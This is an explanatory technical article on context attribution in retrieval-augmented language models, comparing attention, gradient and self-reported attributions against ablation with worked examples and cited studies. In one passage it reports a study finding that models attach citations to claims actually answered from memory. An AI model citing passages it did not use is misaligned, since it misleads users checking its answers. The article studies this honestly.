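# Testing attention, gradient and self-reported context attributions against ablation

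## What does it mean to say that a model used a passage?

Context attribution is the task of working out which parts of a language model's input shaped a particular piece of its output. A search assistant or legal research tool typically fetches documents, places them in the model's input beside the user's question and has the model answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Knowing which document the answer came from helps with checking the answer, removing documents that don't affect it, and catching instructions that an attacker planted in a web page. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the task in *ContextCite* and tried it on all three uses.

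In an invented example, a user asks what year the Tellmouth Bridge opened, and the system gives the model three passages. Passage A, a council notice, gives the year as 1934. Passage B, a short biography of the bridge's engineer, and passage C, a walking guide to the river, don't include the year. The model replies, "The bridge opened in 1934."

The three passages together are the context, and each is a source, meaning a part of the context that receives a score for its influence. Whoever sets up the analysis chooses the size of a source, which could be a token (a word or word fragment, the unit in which these models read and write), a sentence, a whole passage or one turn of a conversation. The response is the text the model generated, or the span of it that someone wants to explain. An attributor is any method that gives each source a number, its attribution score, for how much it influenced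 the response.

Researchers usually measure a passage's influence by how much it changes the probability of the response. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "The bridge opened in 1934" gives the probability of that whole response, given the question and the passages. Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. A fall of 0.69 in log-probability means that the response has become half as likely, whatever its starting point, and a fall of 1.10 means a third as likely.

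### Supporting an answer and causing it

In everyday speech, saying that a model "used" a passage can mean that the passage supports what the model wrote, or that it caused the model to write it. Usually both are true, but one can be true without the other, so *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first relation corroborative and the second contributive.

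Corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support the response, whether or not the model drew on them. Worledge and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no test on two pieces of text, with three versions: the source contains the statement word for word, the statement is a fair paraphrase of something in the source, or the statement follows logically from the source. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that influenced the response, using a counterfactual test of what would have happened without the source. Worledge and colleagues' formal definition of contributive attribution concerns training data, so it compares the model with one trained without a given document. An appendix suggests making the same kind of comparison for the input, using a prompt that lacks the passage. This second version applies to passages in a context.

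Whether a passage corroborates an answer doesn't depend on which model gave the answer, but a contributive score applies only to one model and one prompt. Passage A supports "1934" no matter who wrote the sentence. Whether A contributed depends on whether this particular model would have written "1934" without it.

Contributive and corroborative attribution can give different results. Cohen-Wang and Shah's group describe a model that misreads a fact in the context and states something false. No passage supports the false statement, so a corroborative method may return nothing, while a contributive method should point to the misread fact, which a person correcting the mistake needs to see. A passage can also support an answer that the model had already learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of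 a documentation passage stating that a function called df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for data tables. The user needs this passage to check the answer, but removing it may barely change the response, so its contributive score can be near zero. They therefore distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries, and they warn that a system that discards low-scoring passages could throw away the evidence. This is a fair objection to reading a contributive score as a measure of relevance, but a weaker one to the score itself, which is meant to measure only what changed the response.

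A model can answer from memory even when the retrieved passages contain the answer. To measure how often this happens, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers containing a value, such as a date, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced the value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original value cannot have read it in the edited passages, so the test counts the claim as coming from memory. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, this was true of between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims with a clear outcome. The four larger models still attached citations to at least 89 percent of the claims counted as coming from memory.

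These rates depend on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years away, so none of these percentages is a general rate of answering from memory. Still, answering from memory occurred at every setting, which supports the paper's point that an honest citation requires more than agreement between the passage and the claim.

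### Removing a source

Ablation makes the counterfactual concrete. It means removing one or more sources from the model's input and measuring the change in its output. The simplest version removes one source at a time, and the resulting number is the leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of source *i* = log p(response | question, all sources) − log p(response | question, all sources except *i*)

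A positive effect means the response is less likely without the source, and a negative effect means it is more likely. An effect of zero means the source made no difference. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, call this effect perhaps the simplest and most interpretable notion of a source's importance.

The response stays fixed, so the second term is the probability of the original words under the reduced prompt. The measured effect therefore depends on wording as well as content. Worledge and colleagues raise the same difficulty for training data, using a question about the diameter of the moon with the answer "3,475 kilometers". If the model without the source would say "3,475,000 meters", the original wording has become less likely although the content is the same. If it would say "at least 3,000 kilometers", some of the content has been lost. Both changes can lower the log-probability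 by a similar amount.

To explain one sentence of a longer response, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues use the probability of that sentence given the question, the context and the earlier sentences of the response. If passage A shaped the first sentence and the second only repeats it, A may get little credit for the second, because the first sentence is still in the input when A is removed.

Response length also affects the score, because a longer response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can fall. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the recorded steps of an agent, a model that works through a task in many actions, and divides each log-probability by the number of tokens. This changes comparisons between responses of different lengths but not the ranking of sources for a single response, since all of that response's scores have the same divisor.

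Here are the invented numbers for the bridge question, for every combination of passages.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer | Fall in log-probability from ABC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | – |
| A, B | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| A, C | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| A | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.28 | 1.17 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| none | 0.20 | 1.50 |

The leave-one-out effects come from the three rows with exactly one passage missing. Without A, the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.30, a factor of three, so A's effect is 1.10. B's effect is 0.02 and C's is 0.01. *ContextCite* counts a source as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, and only A meets that threshold. *ContextCite* found a similar pattern with Llama-3-8B on news summaries and question answering, where few sources passed the threshold even when the context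 contained many.

The other rows show that B alone raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.28, which the three effects miss because B adds very little once A is there. The three effects sum to 1.13, whereas removing all three passages together has an effect of 1.50. A leave-one-out effect is the effect of removing one source *while all the others stay*, and some of the objections to ablation start from that condition.

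### Deleting text and masking attention

There are two common ways to remove a source. The obvious one is to delete its text and run the model on what remains. *ContextCite* does this, but notes that it is a design choice, since a placeholder could replace the source instead. Deletion gives the model a prompt that someone might have written, at least when the sources are whole passages. It also moves the later text forward and puts passages next to each other that were previously apart. When the sources are single tokens, it can leave broken sentences.

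The alternative is to leave the text in place and stop the model from reading it. Current language models carry information from one token to another through attention. At each position, many components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens. The weights sum to one, and each head outputs the weighted average of the information at those tokens. An attention mask sets the weights of chosen tokens to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) removes sources this way, applying the mask in every head of every layer. Masking only the last layer would not be enough, because tokens after passage A would already have picked up the date from it in earlier layers, and the model could still get the date from them when generating the response.

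A mask can also be partial. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give each token a survival weight *s* between 0 and 1 and compute the output of a head as

output = Σ *s*ⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ) *u*ⱼ / Σ *s*ⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

where *a*ⱼ is the head's raw score for token *j*, *u*ⱼ is the information it would collect there, and both sums run over the tokens that the head may look at. With *s* = 1 everywhere this is ordinary attention. With *s* = 0 the token drops out of both sums and the remaining shares grow to fill the gap. Values in between turn a passage down gradually, which their mathematics requires. They tried it on a real cousin of the bridge question. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read twelve short news items, only the seventh of which said what color a certain ceramic coating turns when heated, and removing the seventh item caused the largest fall in the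 log-probability of the answer.

Deleting a source and masking it create different inputs, so the two methods can give different scores for the same source. A claim that an attributor agrees with ablation therefore applies only to the kind of removal tested.

### What ablation costs

With *n* sources, leave-one-out takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, one with the full context (the first term of the formula) and one with each reduced context. The bridge question takes four runs. One illustration in *ContextCite* has a context of 98 sentences, which would take 99 runs for a single response. Filling in the full table above takes 2ⁿ runs, which is eight for three passages and 4,096 for twelve.

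A model's computation at a token depends only on that token and those before it, so when a passage is removed, the computations for the text before it can be reused. Suppose the passages are in the order A, B, C. Without reuse, each of the three reduced runs reads two passages, for a total of six. With reuse, the model rereads B and C when A is removed, only C when B is removed, and nothing when C is removed, for a total of three. Liu and colleagues find that reuse saves about half in general. They save much more with approximations, such as scoring whole paragraphs before sentences or using a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Combined, these give a speedup of more than 300 times, and the results are closer to the large model's true leave-one-out effects than those of earlier context attribution methods.

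Liaw and colleagues argue that, in theory, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy does not depend on *n* if the model's output changes smoothly enough as passages fade out. They concede that for their own twelve passages, computing every effect directly may be quicker. Ablation is therefore feasible, but it takes extra computation for every response that someone wants to explain.

### The cheap signals

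Several other signals require little or no computation beyond generating the answer. The model already computes attention weights as it writes, and the simplest attention score averages them over all heads and layers, then adds up the averages for the tokens in each source. Gradient saliency scores a source by how fast the output changes as the embeddings of its tokens change. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Computing this score takes one backward pass, the computation that developers also use in training.

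Citations and self-reports are both text that the model generates. Citations are markers in the answer that point to passages, and the model writes them because its developers trained or prompted it to. A self-report is the model's statement of what its answer relied on, usually in reply to a direct question.

The savings are large. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry timed a score built from attention weights at less than half of one model run, even when they had to recompute the weights, while ablation-based scores of similar quality took at least 32 runs. Whether the cheap number means the same thing is another matter. In the bridge example, suppose that the attention the model pays to the three passages divides as follows:

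| Passage | Leave-one-out effect | Average attention share |
|---|---|---|
| A (council notice, gives the year) | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| B (life of the engineer) | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| C (walking guide) | 0.01 | 0.55 |

Attention and ablation rank the sources in exactly opposite orders. Attention puts the walking guide first, but the guide contains no date, and deleting it lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.90 to 0.89. Ablation's order looks right here because A plainly contains the year. In a prompt of a hundred sentences the right order is not obvious, so researchers need a reference to check attribution scores against. Most use the ablation effects, and judge a signal that takes little compute by how well it predicts what happens when sources are removed.

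## How is agreement with ablation turned into a score?

Attention and ablation ranked the three bridge passages in opposite orders. To compare attributors over thousands of prompts, researchers must turn such disagreements into a number. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this in two ways. They removed the sources that an attributor scored highest and recorded how far the response's log-probability fell, and they removed random groups of sources and checked whether the scores predicted the results. In 2026, Trinh and colleagues still named these two measures as the existing metrics for context attribution. The same scores can get very different results on the two metrics.

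### Removing the highest-scored passages

The top-k drop is the fall in the response's log-probability when the *k* highest-scored sources go together:

top-k drop = log p(response | question, all sources) − log p(response | question, all sources except the *k* highest-scored)

A larger drop means the attributor found passages that mattered more. For the bridge question, the drops can be calculated from the earlier table of probabilities.

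| k | Attention removes | Drop | Leave-one-out scores remove | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0.01 | A | 1.10 |
| 2 | C, B | 0.05 | A, B | 1.28 |
| 3 | all | 1.50 | all | 1.50 |

With *k* = 3 every attributor gets the same result, so *k* has to be small compared with the number of sources. *ContextCite* uses *k* = 1, 3 and 5, mostly with sentences as sources. The result depends only on which sources are in the top *k*, not on the sizes of their scores.

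At *k* = 1, no attributor can beat leave-one-out scores, because the top-scoring source is by definition the one whose removal causes the largest drop. Another attributor can beat them at higher *k*, for example if the context holds two copies of the council notice. Removing either copy alone would change little, so both would get low leave-one-out scores, and an attributor that named both would get the larger top-2 drop.

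Log-probability has no lower bound, so one extreme drop can heavily affect an average over prompts. A response that becomes a million times less likely contributes a drop of 13.8, as much as twelve prompts like the bridge question combined. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) divides by response length, which limits the weight of long responses but not of extreme drops.

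Deleting the text that an explanation highlights is an older test. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that classify texts or answer questions about them, collected datasets in which human annotators had marked the snippets supporting each answer. It calls such snippets rationales, and it also introduced metrics for judging the rationales that a method extracts from a model. Two of them, which *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains in words, compare the model's confidence before and after a deletion:

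comprehensiveness = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(answer | full input) − p(answer | rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it reads the rationale alone. With passage A as the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.04. With passage C, which was selected using attention, comprehensiveness is 0.01 and sufficiency is 0.65.

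Comprehensiveness is close to a top-k drop on plain probabilities. Sufficiency can also show that a passage is enough for the answer even when another passage would have done as well. If a prompt had two copies of the notice, one copy would have a comprehensiveness near zero, but its sufficiency would also be near zero, which is a good score for sufficiency.

Both metrics depend on how a model behaves when part of its input is missing, and a developer can manipulate that behavior. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a detector that recognizes reduced inputs, so that the model can respond to them differently while its answers on complete inputs stay the same. On one dataset, Evidence Inference, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention's rationales from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's F1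 score (a measure of accuracy). The manipulation requires changing the model, so it doesn't undermine a comparison of several attributors on one ordinary model, but it is a good reason not to compare comprehensiveness across models.

### Predicting the results of many removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) comes from research on which training examples shaped a model's output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *TRAK* because they saw problems with the alternatives. Inspecting the top-scored examples by hand is subjective, computing true leave-one-out effects requires retraining the model many times, and success on a side task such as finding mislabeled data may depend on the details of that task. They argued that an attributor should be able to predict how the output changes when the training data change.

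Most attributors give one number per item, so Park and colleagues predict the output for a subset by adding up the scores of the items in it. *ContextCite* carries this over to passages. With *m* random ablations:

LDS = rank correlation between [p(response) under each ablation] and [sum of the scores of the sources kept in each ablation]

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Because only the order matters, using log-probabilities instead of probabilities would give the same LDS. The bridge example has only eight combinations, so all of them can be used.

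| Passages kept | Probability | Rank | Sum of attention scores | Rank | Sum of leave-one-out scores | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
| A, B | 0.89 | 2 | 0.45 | 5 | 1.12 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.88 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 | 1.11 | 3 |
| A | 0.86 | 4 | 0.15 | 7 | 1.10 | 4 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 5 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.03 | 5 |
| B | 0.28 | 6 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.02 | 6 |
| C | 0.25 | 7 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.01 | 7 |
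| none | 0.20 | 8 | 0.00 | 8 | 0.00 | 8 |

The leave-one-out sums put the combinations in the right order, so their LDS is 1.00. For attention, four of the eight ranks are off by three places. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between the two ranks. Here it gives 1 − 216/504 = 0.57. Attention ranks the decisive passage last, but someone who saw only this score would think it a moderately good attributor.

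### Why positive scores look better than they are

Attention weights are never negative, so their sum over a group of passages never falls as passages are added. The probability of the response usually rises too, because more context normally means more support. The two therefore correlate through the number of passages kept, even if the attributor's scores carry no information about which passages matter. An attributor that gave all three passages the same positive score would get an LDS of 0.88 here. Assigning attention's three shares (0.15, 0.30 and 0.55) to the passages at random gives 0.78 on average, with a minimum of 0.57.

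The effect depends on how the ablations are sampled. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep each source with probability one half, independently of the others, so the number kept varies. Park and colleagues draw subsets of equal size. From highest to lowest, the three pairs of bridge passages rank AB, AC, BC by probability and BC, AC, AB by attention sum, so the rank correlation is −1.00. Subtracting a third from each attention share doesn't change the order of the passages, but it lowers the LDS over all eight combinations from 0.57 to −0.37.

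A short calculation shows what is going on. Suppose that the sources' effects *w*ᵢ simply add up, and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of the rank correlation. If each source stays with probability one half, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes is

Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / √(Σ *a*ᵢ² · Σ *w*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ are the attribution scores. With no negative scores and no negative effects, this can't go below zero, however badly the attributor orders the passages. If all subsets have the same size, the same formula applies after subtracting the average from the scores and from the effects, and the result can go all the way to −1.

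Under this formula, an attributor that scores every source equally also earns little credit in a long context if one source has all the influence. With *n* sources, its score is 1/√*n*, which is 0.58 for three sources but only 0.10 for 98. The score is higher when influence is spread over many sources. In the rank version, it is also higher when unimportant sources have tiny but consistent effects, because ranks give the gap of 0.01 between ABC and AB the same weight as the gap of 0.56 between A and BC.

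### Agreement with the leave-one-out ranking

Liu and colleagues wanted cheap approximations to leave-one-out effects, so they compare an attributor's ranking with those effects directly. They compute the true effects for the large model and run a statistical outlier test, the generalized extreme Studentized deviate test, to find the sources with unusually large effects. Then they treat the attributor as a search engine that should list those sources first, and score its ranking with average precision:

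average precision = (1 / number of outliers) × Σ over outliers of (outliers ranked at or above this one / its rank)

The final score is the mean over all prompts. In a simplified example with three passages, the test flags only passage A, though in practice it needs more than three sources to work properly. Leave-one-out scores rank A first and get 1.00, attention ranks it third and gets 0.33, and a random order gets 0.61 on average. With 98 sentences and one outlier, a random order would get about 0.05.

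This measure uses only the ranking of sources, so a method gains nothing just because its scores are positive. Liu and colleagues chose it because only a few sources usually influence a response, and the order of the rest hardly matters. It has every fault of leave-one-out effects, including their failure to detect the influence of duplicated sources. It also doesn't suit self-reports in which a model answers yes or no about each source, because those answers give no ranking. Balanced accuracy suits them better.

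Research on training data raises another problem with leave-one-out references. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) computed LDS for subsets of many sizes and found that correlations dropped sharply for all methods when the subset left out only one training example. This problem only partly applies to contexts. Retraining a model involves randomness that can hide the effect of one example among thousands, while a model with fixed weights gives the same probability for the same prompt every time, apart from rounding.

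### Score maps that cover different amounts of text

A deletion metric can also give misleading scores when attributors select different amounts of text. If the rationale is every passage that scores above 0.5, and an attributor gives all three bridge passages 0.9, the rationale is the whole context. Its comprehensiveness is 0.70, better than the 0.60 for passage A alone, and its sufficiency is a perfect zero, even though the attributor has not distinguished between the passages. The top-k drop prevents this by fixing the number of sources, though not the number of words in them.

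Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same problem in two measures that Zhao and Shan had proposed in 2024. Those measures don't choose a rationale at all. They use each token's score *s*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, as a probability. For soft sufficiency, a token's embedding survives with probability *s*ᵢ and otherwise becomes zero. For soft comprehensiveness, it survives with probability 1 − *s*ᵢ. Writing Δ for the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original and the altered input, and Δ₀ for that distance when every embedding is zero, the measures are

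soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(keeping high scores)) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ(removing high scores) / Δ₀

A high value is good on both tests. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the attribution scores, so a dense map, with many high scores, leaves more of the text in the model's input than a sparse one. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Three sparse gradient methods kept 18 to 21 words and got only 0.087 to 0.089, although they use information from the model and random scores do not.

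Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, choosing α separately for each map so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of tokens. Treating the bridge passages as single tokens, attention's shares average 0.33. To reach π = 0.5, α has to be about 0.6, which turns 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 into 0.32, 0.48 and 0.70. The order stays the same and the expected amount of surviving text now matches that of any other map set to 0.5. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve, so no single value of π decides the outcome.

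After the correction, random scores came last on average in soft sufficiency for both models in the main comparison. The results for soft comprehensiveness are less convincing. On one model, random scores averaged 0.78 and raw attention averaged 0.77. This is due to BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where values ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while no value on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and random scores average 0.50. Dividing by Δ₀ allows values above 1, so an average over datasets depends heavily on whichever dataset has the smallest Δ₀. Huang and Chan also concede that zeroed embeddings may not resemble any natural text, and controlling the amount of text does not fix this.

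### Chance, ceiling and noise

A raw score means little without a random baseline to compare it with. Removing one bridge passage at random lowers the log-probability by 0.38 on average, so attention's drop of 0.01 is worse than chance. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* includes a random baseline for this reason. In one of its tests, removing three segments chosen by ContextCite's method caused a drop of 0.719, while removing three random segments caused a drop of 0.269, over a third as much. For LDS, the random scores should resemble those of the attributor under test. Random positive scores can do well when the number of sources varies, so a baseline of random scores centered on zero, which averages an LDS of zero, makes any attributor with positive scores look informed.

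The agreement score also needs a comparison at its upper end, since 1.00 may be out of reach. The usual choice is a linear model fitted to ablations of the same prompt. To build one, *ContextCite* samples random subsets of the sources, computes the probability *p* of the response given each subset, and converts it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. It then fits one weight per source and a single constant, so that the constant plus the weights of the kept sources is as close as possible to the converted value for each subset. The weights are the attribution scores.

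Ordinary least squares, fitted to all eight bridge combinations, gives weights of 3.09 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.17 for C. Real contexts have far too many combinations to test them all, but few sources matter, so *ContextCite* uses LASSO, a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This lets it handle 98 sentences with 32 ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call such a model "an oracle of sorts" for attributors that must work on new prompts without ablating them, and they fit it with up to 256 ablations. The model can serve as an oracle only if it predicts the results of ablations it wasn't fitted to, because 98 weights can match 32 results exactly without predicting any others.

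A linear ceiling suits attributors that give one score per source, but it leaves out the effects of sources acting together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much this omission matters for groups of training data. Predictions from one nonlinear model correlated at 0.738 with the true outcomes of retraining. Reducing that model to one score per group (its Shapley values, which divide the total effect among the groups) and summing those scores gave a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.386. The paper also describes a case where the sum is the same for every subset, so even exact scores have no defined LDS.

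The effects of removing parts of a context seem to add up more reliably. In *ContextCite*'s example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences drove the response, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects. On Hotpot QA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of removing a paragraph and the summed effects of its sentences. This strongly supports adding scores within a paragraph, but it covers one dataset and provides little evidence about passages that repeat each other.

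Sampling a limited number of ablations also adds noise. If an attributor's scores were unrelated to the true effects, its LDS on one prompt would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√(*m* − 1), which is 0.18 for 32 ablations, 0.10 for 100 and 0.04 for 500. Park and colleagues consider 100 to 500 retrained models enough because they average over many test examples. Averaging also works for contexts, where using 32 ablations on each of 400 prompts reduces the standard deviation from 0.18 for one prompt to about 0.01 for the mean. An LDS for a single response is much less certain, and a gap of 0.1 between two attributors on one prompt could easily be due to chance.

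Training-data attribution has a second source of noise, because two models trained on the same subset differ. This lowers the measured correlation even for a perfect attributor, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for it. Context ablation avoids the problem because the weights and the response text stay fixed across runs. More ablations therefore bring the LDS of a given response closer to the value that all 2ⁿ combinations would give.

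## Why might attention weights or gradients predict the effect of removing a passage?

In a transformer language model, attention is the only step that moves information from one token's position to another. Masking a passage sets its attention weights to zero, so if every head in every layer already gave it a weight of exactly zero, masking it would change nothing. Gradients are derivatives of the log-probability whose fall ablation measures, so they should predict the effect of a small change to a passage. Both arguments are correct, but neither guarantees a good prediction of the effect of completely removing a passage the model attends to.

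### How a head mixes information

At the position where the model is about to write "1934", a head computes a vector called the query from that position's representation. It also computes a key and a value from the representation of each earlier token. The key determines how much attention the token gets, and the value is the information that the head collects from it. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the earlier formula for a head's output then becomes three steps, with *s*ⱼ now standing for the attention weight:

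score *a*ⱼ = query · keyⱼ

weight *s*ⱼ = exp(*a*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*a*ₖ)

output = Σ *s*ⱼ *u*ⱼ

where *u*ⱼ is the value of token *j*. The model adds the output to the representation at that position and passes the result to the next layer. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for tracing an answer back to texts in the prompt, describes the usual intuition, which is that a higher weight on a token means a stronger influence on the representations of the answer's tokens.

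A passage has many tokens, so a method has to combine their weights into one score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add them up, while the baseline in *AttnTrace* takes their average. This choice can reverse a ranking. If the council notice has 20 tokens, the biography 50 and the walking guide 110, then the earlier attention shares of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55 become 0.0075, 0.0060 and 0.0050 per token, and the notice moves from last place to first. Summing is closer to ablation, which removes all of a passage's tokens at once, but it favors long passages.

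Suppose one head reads the three passages, and each passage is a single token whose value is one number for how strongly it favors "1934". Passage A has a value of 10, and the other two each have a value of 1.

| Passage | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without the passage | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 2.93 | −0.58 |
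| C | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 4.00 | −1.65 |

The output with all three passages is 2.35. When a mask removes one, the weights of the others grow until they sum to one again, and a little algebra gives the exact result:

fall in output = *s*ⱼ / (1 − *s*ⱼ) × (*u*ⱼ − output)

The attention weight determines only the first factor. The second is the passage's value minus the head's average, which can be negative. Removing the walking guide raises the output because the guide was taking attention away from the notice. The passage with the highest weight has the largest effect here, but in the wrong direction.

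The formula also shows that a low weight is better evidence about the effect of removing a passage than a high one. As the weight approaches zero, so does the effect of removing the passage from that head, unless its value vector is extremely large. When the weight is high, the effect can be large or small.

### What attention weights leave out

Most directly, attention weights omit the value vector. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 proposal by Kobayashi and colleagues to multiply each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector. In the example, this puts A first, with 1.50 against 0.55 and 0.30. These products do not match the removal effects, because a vector's length has no sign and the product ignores how removing a passage redistributes the attention weights.

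Some attention weight also goes to tokens for reasons unrelated to their content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes models with a special token, called a sink, that collects redundant attention in every layer. Without such a token, the models' deeper layers attend more to the first few tokens. A passage at the start of the prompt could therefore get a high score because of its position.

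Another problem, which also rules out masking only the last layer, is that the walking guide's tokens may already hold the date from the notice, so a head that attends to the guide can pick up the date there. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Suppose that in the first layer the guide's tokens took 60 percent of their information from the notice, and the biography's tokens took 50 percent. The notice's share is then 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.63, against 0.15 for the biography and 0.22 for the guide.

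Rollout gets the order right in this example, but it still uses only the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects that it ignores the values, the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) and the residual connections that carry a position's earlier representation forward. The paper cites earlier work in which translation models still performed well after researchers replaced learned attention with fixed patterns, which suggests that much of a model's computation happens outside the attention weights.

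Attention heads also have different functions. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football report and wrote that Neil Rackers' three field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards long. As it generated that sentence, one head in layer 19 put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while a head in layer 6 and another in layer 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts. A plain average counts all three heads equally, and in a model with a thousand heads, the contribution of one that copies facts from the context can easily be lost in the average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn a separate coefficient for each head.

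Finally, attention weights don't depend on which word the model goes on to write, because the model computes them before it has probabilities for the next token. Suppose the biography said that construction began in 1931, and the model gave "1934" a probability of 0.6 and "1931" a probability of 0.3. Some of the attention to the biography would then support "1931". If the model wrote "1934", removing the biography might make that word more likely, which is a negative leave-one-out effect. The biography's attention weight would still be positive, and it would be the same if the model had written "1931". Pramanik and colleagues argue that a score for a generated token has to depend on that token, and they define their score using the token's log-probability. Gradients of the log-probability meet this requirement automatically.

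### The gradient as the first term of a series

For the partial mask described earlier, let *w*ᵢ be the amount by which source *i* has faded, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), and let φ(*w*) be the log-probability of the response. The leave-one-out effect is φ(0) − φ(*e*ᵢ), where *e*ᵢ means that source *i* has faded completely and the others haven't faded at all. If the function is smooth enough, a Taylor series, which predicts a function's value elsewhere from its derivatives at one point, gives

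leave-one-out effect of source *i* = −(φ′ᵢ + φ″ᵢᵢ / 2 + φ‴ᵢᵢᵢ / 6 + …)

with all derivatives taken at the full prompt. One backward pass computes φ′ᵢ for every source at once. The gradient is therefore a linear forecast of the effect, and it is accurate when the later terms are small.

For the single head above, every term in the series is *s*ⱼ times the one before it, so the first term accounts for a fraction 1 − *s*ⱼ of the true change. That is 85 percent for the notice and 45 percent for the walking guide. The gradient gives the correct signs, which attention weights cannot, but it is least accurate for the passages that take up most of a head's attention.

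Converting log-odds to a probability adds another error to the gradient's prediction. Suppose that a passage's evidence adds to the log-odds of the answer, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and that removing A lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, and so the log-odds from 2.20 to −0.85. At *p* = 0.90, the log-probability changes by only 0.10 per unit of log-odds, so the gradient predicts that it will fall by 0.30, but it actually falls by 1.10. If the probability had started at 0.999 and still fallen to 0.30, the predicted fall would be 0.008 and the actual fall 1.20. This is called saturation: when the probability is close to 1, a small change in the evidence barely affects it, even if removing the evidence lowers it substantially.

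For a response of one token, saturation shrinks all the sources' scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Saturation can change the order in longer responses. If the model was nearly certain of "1934" but uncertain whether to begin with "The" or "It", the gradient of the whole response mostly reflects the passages that affected the opening word.

Pramanik and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function log(1 + eˣ), which is almost flat when *x* is very negative, and propose adding second derivatives (the Hessian). In their example, this helps only a little. At *x* = −6 the slope is 0.0025, so the linear forecast for moving to *x* = 0 is a rise of 0.015, while the true rise is 0.69. The second derivative at −6 is also about 0.0025, and including it raises the forecast only to 0.06. The second-order formula they quote is exact only if the second derivative is taken at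 some unknown point between the start and end of the move, but their method takes it at the input. Their full score also includes the change in the next-token distribution when each token is masked, so part of it is ablation, which requires one run per token.

### Sources that stand in for each other

The series for the effect of removing two sources together includes a term with their mixed second derivative, φ″ᵢⱼ, which doesn't appear in the series for removing either one alone. Adding up gradients leaves this term out.

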